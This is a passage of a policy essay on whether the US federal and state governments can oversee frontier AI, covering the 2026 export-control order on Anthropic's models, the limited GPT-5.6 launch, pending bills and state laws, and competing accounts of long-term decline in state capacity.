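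Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department doesn't have to seek public comment before sending one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed this letter or needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a memo from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

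The order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied to nearly all foreigners. Using Fable also may not count as an export. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the foreigner's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable's users read its answers but never see its code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover.

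Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could copy the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules exempt compiled programs from this kind of control, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. The same reasoning would seem to exempt access to a model.

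A legal technology firm sued on 23 June. A week later, Commerce lifted the controls after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The courts may therefore never decide whether the order was legal, and a later administration could issue a similar one without knowing whether it had the authority.

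### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed but told staff this was not how the company wanted to release models in the long term.

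On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to government-approved organisations, about 20 of them according to the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

Officials cited no legal authority for any of this, and people disagree about how voluntary it was. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had called Altman to warn against a public release without approval. After the testing ended, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. In July, Kessler told Congress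 that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

### Whether the government was fast and capricious

The forum post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* says the government acted "immediately and strongly, if capriciously" once Mythos appeared. It was fast at stopping models but took much longer to make rules. Two months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the June executive order, partly because officials were fighting over how strict the order should be. The agencies then had until 1 August to write the voluntary testing framework. The White House said they had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework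 was still secret on 10 September.

Some details of the framework came out of a meeting with more than ten AI companies on 4 August. Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the framework left out models that anyone can download. The White House had not put any one official or department in charge of the framework, and the cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together.

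The argument that the government acted capriciously starts with its earlier quarrel with Anthropic, which *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes. In February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that the label had been right. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills.

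Ten days later, though, the administration restricted OpenAI too. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so officials were probably reacting to what the companies' models could do rather than simply punishing Anthropic. Kahn also quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its own product as so dangerous.

The process was still capricious. Officials sent one company a binding order and made a private request to the other, then let both release their models within three weeks. They gave Anthropic no written reasons and published no threshold that a model had to stay under, so companies couldn't prepare to meet it. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint before the August meeting, and so did Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process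 set by statute.

The testing of GPT-5.6 also gives some idea of CAISI's capacity. The center needed up to two weeks to test that one model, with the developer's experts available. If, for example, 20 frontier models came out each year and each took two weeks, testing them one at a time would take 40 weeks. CAISI would have trouble if three companies launched models in the same month, or if a developer refused to send experts.

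### What the president has said and done since

Trump's own position kept changing in the autumn. On 14 September he called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early October he had hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to largely police themselves.

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would coordinate federal work on AI, consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, Sacks, and the head of OPM, whose role could matter if the government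 decides to hire more AI experts. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its report is therefore due around 1 February 2027. The task force brings existing officials together but gives them no new legal powers.

In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Some of these statements are compatible, since someone can think extinction is a silly worry and still want to keep hacking tools away from criminals. They suggest that his willingness to act depends on the danger.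 He has intervened over cyberattacks, but so far mostly not over loss of control of AI systems.

### What a president can do without Congress

A president who wants to restrain an AI company has several tools, and presidents have already used most of them.

| Power | Use on AI companies so far | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The June 2026 order to Anthropic | They cover only foreign users, and using a model remotely may not be an export |
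| Defense Production Act | Biden's 2023 order, which made developers report on their most powerful models | Congress has to keep renewing the act |
| Government purchasing | Trump's February 2026 order against using Anthropic's models | It affects only sales to the government and its contractors |
| Economic sanctions | No known use on access to a model | The law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers |
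| Private requests | The limited launch of GPT-5.6 | A company can refuse, at some risk |

The second row draws on LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The paper explains that the Defense Production Act dates from an earlier era of national emergencies and that Congress has let four of its seven parts lapse. Biden used the Act's information-gathering power, a much milder step than blocking an AI model's release.

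The June order affected American users only by accident, so it doesn't show that a president can switch off any American model. It concerned foreigners, and a company that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans. Downloadable models are even harder to control, because the export rules exempt software that the developer has already published widely. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints, which software doesn't.

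Even members of Congress seem to doubt that export law covers remote use. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend it to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered them.

Congress would also have to pass a law to require every frontier developer to hold a licence, make developers liable for what their models do, replace state laws with a national standard, or fund inspectors. The June executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licensing system. A later president could revoke the order in a day but would still need a law to require licences.

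The president can therefore act quickly against one company in a crisis, but a lasting system of rules has to come from Congress. Kessler defended the current approach to the House committee, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His bureau was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Keith Self, a Republican congressman, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before paying for more enforcement.

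### The three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Backers | Main differences | What the regulator would need |
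|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Testers, and lawyers who can defend a decision to block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The same, plus enough staff to decide on every advanced model without long queues |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The same as the FRONTIER Act, plus resident inspectors and an agreed way to measure how fast capabilities are growing |

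The last column is an inference from what each bill would have the government do. Any of the three would give officials the authority they lacked in June, but would also require the Commerce Department to do far more than it can now. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could concentrate on the few models that look worrying. The MONITOR Act would make it responsible for every advanced release, so a shortage of staff would either delay safe models or push officials into approving models they hadn't properly tested. The SAFE AI Act would require the most people with rare skills, because inspectors would have to understand a developer's unreleased work well enough to notice what the developer had missed.

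Another problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those parts would take effect on 1 July 2028, less than seven months before the next president takes office. That president would appoint the officials who would either carry it out or neglect it.

### What the states have done

State legislatures have moved ahead of Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at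 the same time. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such rule in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws mainly require companies to disclose their practices, which suits states that cannot test frontier models themselves. The penalties are light. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Still, the laws give the public some information that the federal government keeps secret. They may also shape a federal law. Gao reports that OpenAI wants the large states to pass similar rules and Congress then to adopt them nationwide, replacing the state versions. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.

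The states have capacity problems too. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports a November survey of 33 states and territories by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers. At least 46 states now have someone in charge of AI, but 76 percent of the officials who responded were the first to hold their job as currently defined. Three-quarters said a lack of staff was one of their biggest challenges, and 56 percent had no dedicated budget. Only 44 percent could set AI policies for the whole state government on their own authority, and just over half could enforce them.

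Most of the officials in the survey oversee how state agencies use AI, such as which tools a transport department may buy. They don't usually enforce laws against frontier developers. In California, for example, incident reports go to the state's emergency services office. The survey is therefore better evidence about whether states could use AI well in their unemployment offices than about whether they could catch Anthropic or OpenAI breaking the law.

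### Were Republicans well placed to handle AI safety?

Just after the 2024 election, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Ball later served briefly in the Trump administration and helped write the Action Plan. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, he complained that Democrats used every policy to pursue all their other causes at once. He cited Biden-era guidance that encouraged companies to consult environmental groups, civil society organisations and many others before releasing or even using AI. With so many aims, he thought, nobody could concentrate on catastrophic risks. Republicans might instead hire good technical people, leave them alone, and build partnerships with frontier companies. Ball called this an opportunity, not a prediction, and said it would take effort and compromise.

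Part of Washington's approach has held up well. The administration has concentrated on a few serious dangers, mainly cyberattacks. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with most frontier developers. A Republican president who had promised to deregulate AI also became the first president to hold back frontier models, which few people would have guessed in 2024.

The part about technical staff has gone badly, given the turnover and secrecy at CAISI. The administration also had cultural causes of its own. Trump attacked state AI laws partly because he thought they would produce "Woke AI", and the dispute with Anthropic was political before it was technical. Ball himself wrote that he could not tell whether the June order was a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme national security hawkishness, but that it was "simply cartoonish" either way. He found it absurd to bar Britons from American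 models while favouring chip exports to China.

Ball's view of Democrats has also held up only in part. The bills from the Democrats Trahan and Schiff deal fairly narrowly with dangerous models. A bill from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is much closer to what Ball was complaining about. According to a commenter on the 2028 primaries post, it would ban new data centres until Congress had passed a long list of laws, including protections for workers and a review system for models.

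Nobody can know how a Democratic administration would have handled Mythos. It might have kept Biden's reporting rules and learned more about the model in advance, or it might have spent months consulting interest groups. A model that could find security flaws across the world's software would probably have alarmed either party into acting, so the events of June 2026 are weak evidence about which would do better next time.

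## The case that American state capacity is in long-term decline

The federal government's present weakness could be the result of one president, one party, or a decline that began decades ago. Each explanation leads to a different forecast of what the government will be like in, say, 2035, and so matters to the case for delay.

### Three readings of the same weakness

The exceptional reading is that President Trump caused the decline. Sitaraman attributes this view to Joe Biden, who said in 2019 that people would remember the Trump years as an aberration. The cyclical reading is that Republican administrations take agencies apart and Democratic ones rebuild them. Many liberal legal scholars think roughly this, and some trace the pattern back to Nixon and Reagan. The secular, or long-term, reading, which Sitaraman defends, is that capacity has been falling since about 1970 under both parties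 and that Trump's second term has sped up the fall.

Sitaraman's article is not about AI, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Reading | Main cause | After a change of president | What it means for a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Trump | Recovery under any successor | Waiting until after January 2029 should help |
| Cyclical | Republican administrations | Recovery under a Democrat, new losses under the next Republican | The outcome depends on who is in office when the delay ends |
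| Secular | Lasting features of American politics and law | Decline continues, perhaps more slowly | A longer delay means a weaker government |

Sitaraman argues that Democrats can't repair the damage to state capacity before they lose office again. He doesn't dispute that Republicans do much of that damage, so he disagrees with the cyclical reading mainly about rebuilding.

### Breaking is quicker than building

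Sitaraman lists fifteen dynamics that reduce state capacity. The first, and perhaps the most important, is that an administration can dismiss specialists in weeks, but the next one can't quickly hire people with decades of experience in the same work. Seven months into the Obama administration, Attorney General Eric Holder said that the "wounds" to the Justice Department's civil rights division were deep and would take time to heal.

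The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a more recent example. Congress approved about $80 billion for it in 2022, and its staff grew from roughly 79,000 to 102,000 by January 2025, then fell below 76,000 less than six months later.

Sitaraman concludes that capacity moves two steps back and at best one step forward, which would make a pure cycle implausible. But that depends on how fast capacity is cut and rebuilt, and for how long. Suppose an agency starts with a capacity of 100, one administration cuts it by 20 percent in its first year, and the next adds 3 points a year for four years. The agency recovers only to 92, and another round of cuts and rebuilding leaves it at about 86, a long-term decline. If the second administration instead adds 5 points a year, or adds 3 points a year for two terms, the agency gets back to at least 100. Capacity can therefore cycle even when cuts are much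 faster than rebuilding, provided that the administrations that rebuild it stay in office long enough.

The IRS ended up with slightly fewer staff than it started with, which fits either reading. It may have lost more capacity than the drop in headcount implies, because a new recruit can't do all the work of an experienced auditor.

### Failures that spread and promises that fail

Sitaraman borrows his second dynamic, contagion, from the 2008 financial crisis, when the collapse of Lehman Brothers damaged firms across the financial system. State and local governments, charities and companies similarly depend on federal programmes. If the postal service closes offices and delivers less often, benefit cheques and passport renewals arrive late. Weak air traffic control would hurt airlines, freight and tourism. Some of these effects could in turn weaken the government itself.

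One institution's failure may spread to others, but it won't necessarily do so, because other institutions sometimes make up for it. When the federal government changed its vaccine policies in 2025, groups of western and northeastern states started issuing their own recommendations. States can replace federal advice fairly easily, but they would have much more trouble replacing federal tests of frontier AI models.

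Breaking promises makes the government harder to trust in the future. A state outlasts its leaders, so people can lend it money and sign long contracts with it. Sitaraman worries that future partners will be wary because the administration canceled hundreds of contracts and grants in 2025. The administration replied that it was ending wasteful spending, and every new government has some right to change its predecessor's priorities. Even so, a partner who has lost one contract will probably ask for more money up front next time.

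This could matter in an AI emergency, when the government might need companies to build secure computing centres or stockpile protective equipment. Those companies would have to trust the kind of promise to buy that Operation Warp Speed relied on.

### Standing still as a form of decline

Sitaraman names the fourth dynamic after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A government that stays the same while society grows larger and more complicated falls behind. Since 1950, the US population has more than doubled, finance has become far more complicated, and technology platforms have grown without a dedicated regulator. Federal civilian employment has stayed roughly flat over much of that time.

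This claim about relative capacity is easier to defend than a claim that the government can do less than it once could. It also makes the case for long-term decline less dramatic, since a delay that slowed the growth of AI's problems could help even a government whose capacity stayed the same.

Politicians also gain little from investing in administration. Voters notice a tax cut but not a new computer system at the tax agency, and they rarely reward anyone for preventing a disaster. Lewis adds that the benefits may take five to seven years to appear, by which time the president who made the investment may have left office.

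### What Bednar and Lewis found about presidents

*Presidential Investment in the Administrative State* (Bednar and Lewis, 2023) tested this claim about incentives in two ways. It first measured how long Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden took to nominate someone for each vacant post that needed Senate approval, on the assumption that presidents act sooner on what they care about. The data covered 4,491 vacancies but included only about the first year and a half of Biden's term.

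At any given time, presidents were 59 percent more likely to nominate someone for a pure policy job, such as legislative affairs or legal work, than for other jobs. They were about a third less likely to nominate someone for a pure management job, such as finance or personnel. They also took longer to nominate people to agencies whose outlook differed from their own. Obama took an average of 134 days for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 191 for Homeland Security, while Trump took 384 for the EPA and 250 for Homeland Security.

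The second test was a survey of senior federal officials, run between June and December 2020, about how much effort the White House made to ensure that their agency had what it needed to do its job. More than half of the 1,216 who answered said little or none, and about 21 percent said a good bit or a great deal. Bednar and Lewis conclude that presidents neglect most agencies, neither building them up nor taking them apart.

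The evidence for neglect is decent but not conclusive. Only 9 percent of the officials invited completed the survey, and all of them described one administration during a pandemic. Slow nominations also may not do much harm. A former Obama personnel official told the researchers that career staff often do management-only jobs competently until an appointee arrives. Bednar and Lewis also found that presidents filled posts faster in agencies with the least skilled staff, so they don't completely ignore weak agencies.

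Sitaraman cites this study and adds that Congress, too, has few incentives to invest in capacity. The survey gives some reason to doubt the claim about Congress, because just over half of the officials said congressional committees made a good bit or a great deal of effort for their agency.

The results fit the cyclical reading only loosely. Bednar and Lewis checked whether Republican presidents invest less in regulatory agencies, but the evidence was inconsistent and they hesitated to draw a conclusion. They also give examples that don't fit a partisan pattern. The first Trump administration wanted much more money and staff for the Justice Department's antitrust division, and the Obama administration largely neglected the Department of Veterans Affairs until a scandal in 2014.

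The study suggests that an AI agency's capacity would depend a lot on whether the president cares about its work and trusts its staff. Presidents tended to fill posts sooner in agencies that carried out their priorities, although this was clear in only one of four versions of the analysis. In the survey, priority agencies had more White House support only when they also shared the president's political leaning. If a president made AI a top priority but saw the AI testers as political opponents, the testers might do worse than if the president had ignored them.

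### The rest of the fifteen dynamics

Sitaraman treats weak political incentives as part of the Red Queen effect, which leaves eleven more dynamics.

| Dynamic | How it weakens the state, in Sitaraman's account |
|---|---|
| Distrust of state power | Americans fear strong government, so they run programmes through states and private groups |
| Neoliberal policy | From the late 1970s both parties deregulated, privatised and cut taxes |
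| Attacks on the bureaucracy | Presidents of both parties have belittled it, and the public trusts it less |
| Gridlock | Congress rarely creates new programmes or rules, and relies on budget bills that can't contain them |
| Hidden, complicated policies | People don't see what the government does for them, so they don't defend it |
| Procedure | Agencies must consult, explain and then defend their decisions in court |
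| Cautious elites | Officials avoid bold reforms that could hurt their careers |
| Weaker counterweights | Unions and farmers' movements that once demanded a stronger state have shrunk |
| Courts | Judges have narrowed what agencies can do without clear instructions from Congress |
| Wealthy donors | Rich people and companies spend money on politics to resist taxes and regulation |
| Divided coalitions | Neither party is united behind building a stronger state |

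Sitaraman thinks this list is long enough to shift the burden of proof onto people who believe the decline is exceptional or cyclical. But its length shouldn't settle the question, because he doesn't estimate how large each effect is or look as hard for forces that strengthen the state, such as better technology.

Some of the dynamics are also too old to explain a decline since 1970. Americans already distrusted central power in 1787, so that distrust may explain why their government is weaker than some others, but not why it would be weaker now than during the moon landings. The evidence on procedure is also disputed. Sitaraman notes in a footnote that Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, who studied federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990, found only "mixed and relatively weak" evidence that it had become seriously slower.

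The change in the courts is a stronger argument because it is recent and could stop a cycle from completing. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Companies had already sued over many Biden administration rules, on subjects from overtime pay to credit card fees, and judges blocked many of them. Sitaraman argues that the new doctrines hurt Democrats more than Republicans, because Democrats more often want agencies to do something new, but a future administration of either party would face the same problem if it tried to regulate AI under an old statute.

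### Spending and staff since 1960

Federal employment has risen 26 percent since 1960 by Lewis's figures, while real spending has risen far more. He says the government does five times as much with modestly more staff, and calculates that employment would have had to pass 11.5 million to keep pace. But by his own figures spending rose 7.5-fold, so keeping pace would have required about 17 million employees.

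Official figures also show a large rise in federal spending, about sevenfold between 1960 and 2025 after inflation. The White House budget office's historical tables put spending at about $92 billion in 1960 and $7 trillion in 2025, in the dollars of each year, and consumer prices rose about elevenfold over that time. Lewis's total for 2025, $5.5 trillion, is lower because he uses the prices of an earlier year. Lindsey, writing for the Niskanen Center in 2021, gives a fivefold rise, which matches the growth in spending up to just before the pandemic.

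The two also count employees differently. Lewis uses a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that includes the Postal Service's roughly 600,000 workers. Lindsey uses personnel records that exclude them and gets about 2.1 million employees, only slightly more than in 1960. By either count, federal employment has grown far less than spending.

That doesn't prove decline, because much of the extra spending takes few people to administer. Doubling a pension, for example, doesn't double the work of paying it. Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and interest made up about 20 percent of federal spending in 1960 and about 60 percent in 2025. Without those four items, real spending rose about three and a half times.

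Productivity could account for the rest. If federal workers had become 2 percent more productive each year from 1960 to 2025, about the average for American business, each would have done about 3.6 times as much work in 2025 as in 1960. A workforce 26 percent larger would then have done about 4.5 times as much, more than enough to keep up with the three-and-a-half-fold rise. Productivity probably didn't grow that fast in jobs like inspection or diplomacy, where a person's time is most of the service. But nobody knows whether it did across the government, so the ratio of spending to staff can't show whether capacity fell.

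The age of the federal workforce is more worrying. Lindsey reports that only 6.8 percent of federal employees were under 30, compared with 20 percent of the US workforce. Among the government's IT workers, people over 50 outnumbered people under 30 by 19 to 1. These figures suggest that even before the recent cuts, the government was struggling to recruit people who might understand AI.

### Government through contractors and grantees

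The federal government also relies on people it doesn't employ for much of its work. Lindsey reports that it spends about as much on contractors as on its own payroll. State and local governments, which run many federally funded programmes, grew from about 6 million employees in 1960 to about 20 million today.

Lewis argues that this has left the federal government with a workforce of lawyers, managers and rule writers, which has high capacity for making policy and buying things but low capacity for delivering services directly. The government once built ships in its own yards and now buys them. The US Agency for International Development once employed engineers who worked on projects abroad, but later hired mostly planners and supervisors for projects that others carried out.

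Supervising outsiders creates extra work. Federal purchasing rules run to more than 2,000 pages, and officials tend to check whether a contractor followed them because that is easier than checking whether the programme worked. When something fails, it may be unclear who was at fault. Relying on outsiders also makes the government's role less visible to voters. A veteran who gets a federally backed home loan deals with a bank, and Lewis thinks this gives the veteran little reason to support spending on the agency that backs the loan.

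Contracting can also add capacity if the government has enough experts to choose good contractors and judge their work. The political scientist John DiIulio, whom Lindsey quotes, thinks it no longer has enough, and calls the civil service "overloaded, not bloated". For AI, a small team that can tell a good safety test from a bad one might be more useful than a large team that only manages contracts.

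### How both parties contributed

Lindsey blames the right and the left for different mistakes. He argues that the right's reasonable suspicion of big government turned into contempt for public service. Republicans held down spending on domestic programmes and made it politically risky to raise civil servants' pay. Discretionary domestic spending, which Congress sets each year, fell from about 5 percent of the economy in the late 1970s to about 3 percent in 2019. It still rose in real terms because the economy nearly tripled.

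Left-wing reformers of the 1960s and 1970s wanted the government to do more but didn't trust it. They had seen city planners flatten neighbourhoods and regulators side with the industries they supervised. So they gave citizens more rights to comment on decisions, see documents and sue. Lindsey argues that these rights ended up helping the groups with the most lawyers, including the industries the reformers had wanted to restrain.

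The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the result a "vetocracy", a system in which so many people can block a decision that the government struggles to make or carry out coherent policy. Lindsey's main example is construction, where environmental reviews and lawsuits can hold up a project for years. Sitaraman uses the word more broadly, to include the checks and balances that make it hard to pass laws.

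If this account is right, electing the other party would remove only some of the obstacles, because each party has its own habits that weaken the state. That supports the view that the decline is long-term. But Lindsey attributes the damage largely to ideas, and in 2021 he saw signs that people on both sides were reconsidering theirs. Ideas can change within a decade or two, so the decline need not be permanent even if both parties caused it.

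Complaints about vetocracy can obscure the benefits of procedure. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took effect within hours, with hardly any procedure and without published reasons or a clear legal basis. Requiring a fuller process, published reasons and a clear legal basis would have made the order fairer but slower. Sitaraman counts lawful, reasoned decisions as part of state capacity, so by his definition removing procedures can weaken the state as well as strengthen it.

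### Whether the moon landings are a fair baseline

Sitaraman measures decline from the late 1960s or early 1970s, using the moon landings of 1969 to 1972 as a symbolic high point, and admits that the exact date is arbitrary. The choice still affects the answer, because a comparison that starts from a peak will almost always show decline.

The Apollo programme complicates the argument against outsourcing, because most of the about 400,000 people who worked on it at its height were employed by contractors. But NASA had many engineers of its own who could supervise the work, so Apollo may show that contracting works when the government keeps enough expertise.

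In other respects the government of 1970 was weaker than today's. The EPA opened only that December, and emissions of the most common air pollutants have since fallen by more than three-quarters. About a quarter of Americans over 65 were poor. That share has fallen to about a tenth, largely because Social Security became more generous. Administration in that period was also not always rational or lawful. In 1971 President Nixon suspected the Bureau of Labor Statistics of slanting the unemployment figures, and had an aide count the Jews among its senior staff.

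Those who think state capacity is in long-term decline could answer that the government achieved the gains in pensions and clean air with laws passed around 1970, and that Congress has passed few comparable laws since. Sitaraman counts only one significant pollution statute since 1990. This is good evidence that the state has become less able to adapt, but weaker evidence that it has become worse at carrying out existing laws.

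### What direct measures of agencies suggest

*Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance* (Krause and Lewis, 2025) comes closer to measuring capacity itself. It estimates how well 135 federal departments and agencies functioned between 2002 and 2024, using employee surveys, staff turnover and other records, and ratings by other officials who relied on an agency's services. Krause and Lewis tried to separate an agency's internal health from its budget and from outcomes it can't control.

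The EPA and the State Department declined during Trump's first term and recovered under Biden, as the cyclical reading predicts. Other agencies did not follow this pattern. The Department of Veterans Affairs dipped under Obama, before its 2014 scandal, and the Labor Department's office for veterans' employment deteriorated sharply under Biden. Homeland Security did poorly for most of the period, while NASA did well.

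The recoveries are evidence against the strongest version of Sitaraman's claim about breaking and building, because those two agencies regained at least some of what they had lost within four years. But the estimates rely heavily on what employees say about their agency as a place to work, and morale can recover as soon as a friendlier president arrives, before the agency has rebuilt its lost expertise. The first Trump administration also cut much less deeply than the second.

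Lewis reports that agencies' capacity to make policy changed only slowly through 2024. The study he cites, by Nicholas Bednar, covers 1998 to 2021, so it can't support his claim for 2022 to 2024. Slow change over two decades is hard to reconcile with Lewis's remark that America's "governance infrastructure is crumbling across the board". Both could hold if the government kept its ability to write policy but lost some of its ability to carry it out, or if its capacity held steady while its tasks grew, though neither would be a general collapse.

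Tax collection, one of the most basic things a state does, provides similar evidence. Lindsey reports that the tax gap, the share of taxes owed that people don't pay, stayed at around 15 percent for 30 years. That result is poor but stable.

Lewis says the Defense Department and Immigration and Customs Enforcement gained capacity while the State Department lost it. If decline is uneven in this way, a later government might be better than today's at military cyber defence but worse at helping people who lose their jobs. If the security agencies grew while the civilian ones shrank, the government might also be better able to misuse AI against its own citizens.

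### Whether the main weakness is in the states

In *The State Capacity Crisis* (2025), law professors Nicholas Bagley and David Schleicher argue that the debate focuses on the wrong level of government, because the main weakness is in state and local government. Sitaraman cites their paper for the point that state and local capacity is often weak, but he otherwise writes mostly about the federal government.

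The objection is serious because states and cities do much of the work of government. They have about seven times as many employees as the federal government, and they run schools, police forces, public health departments and most transport. The worst delays in paying unemployment benefits in 2020, for example, happened in state offices.

If Bagley and Schleicher are right, all three readings give too much weight to the White House. A new president could rehire federal experts and still depend on 50 state governments, each with its own budget, legislature and software. Federal money can help, but states have to spend it well, and Congress can take it back, as it did with half the money meant to modernise unemployment systems.

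This matters a great deal for mass unemployment or an engineered epidemic, where the response depends on state benefit offices and local health departments, but less for testing frontier models or restricting their release, which are mainly federal jobs. A delay would help with unemployment or an epidemic only if the states used the time to improve, and they might not under a president of either party.

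## The case that state capacity will recover

People who think a later government will handle AI better usually expect one of two improvements. Voters could elect a president who worries more about AI and who could change federal policy on the first day in office. Agencies could also regain the staff, procedures and equipment they have lost, but that would take years. A president who took office in January 2029 wanting to restrain AI would start with roughly the agencies that exist now.

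### Whether the 2028 primaries could decide AI policy

Seth Herd argues in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that people who fear AI should help elect a president from either party who shares that fear. Herd thinks a president could slow AI companies without waiting for Congress. He expects that by the general election, public concern will make every candidate sound cautious, sincerely or not. The primaries would then be the best chance to pick someone sincere, and the time to persuade the likely candidates would be from now through 2027.

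A commenter replied that AI would not decide many primary votes. In the poll the commenter cites, about a third of voters call the economy the most important issue and 7 percent choose immigration, but AI isn't on the list. On AI, 22 percent side with the Democrats and 23 percent with the Republicans, while 51 percent don't care or see no difference, compared with about 20 percent who choose neither party on immigration, crime, the environment and abortion.

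Herd accepts that AI matters little to most voters now, but thinks this could change as abruptly as opinion about Covid-19 did in early 2020. Voters' top concerns are so scattered that if 7 percent named AI as theirs, the share that names immigration, it would be enough to affect what candidates say and whom they hire. Herd also expects politicians who say they are worried about AI to end up believing it, which is plausible but hard to count on.

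Polls from autumn 2026 give both sides some support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

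Those opinions probably decided few votes in the November midterms. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving around 3 in 10 for all other issues.

Data centres are a partial exception. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42 percent of registered voters said that limiting their construction was very important or the most important issue to them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. It also quotes an analysis that found anti-tech or anti-data-centre advertisements from Democrats in more than 130 races. But someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on how the government should test frontier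 models. The results suggest that candidates can win votes by attacking the AI industry, but not that voters would reward a president for hiring inspectors.

### Where the likely candidates stand

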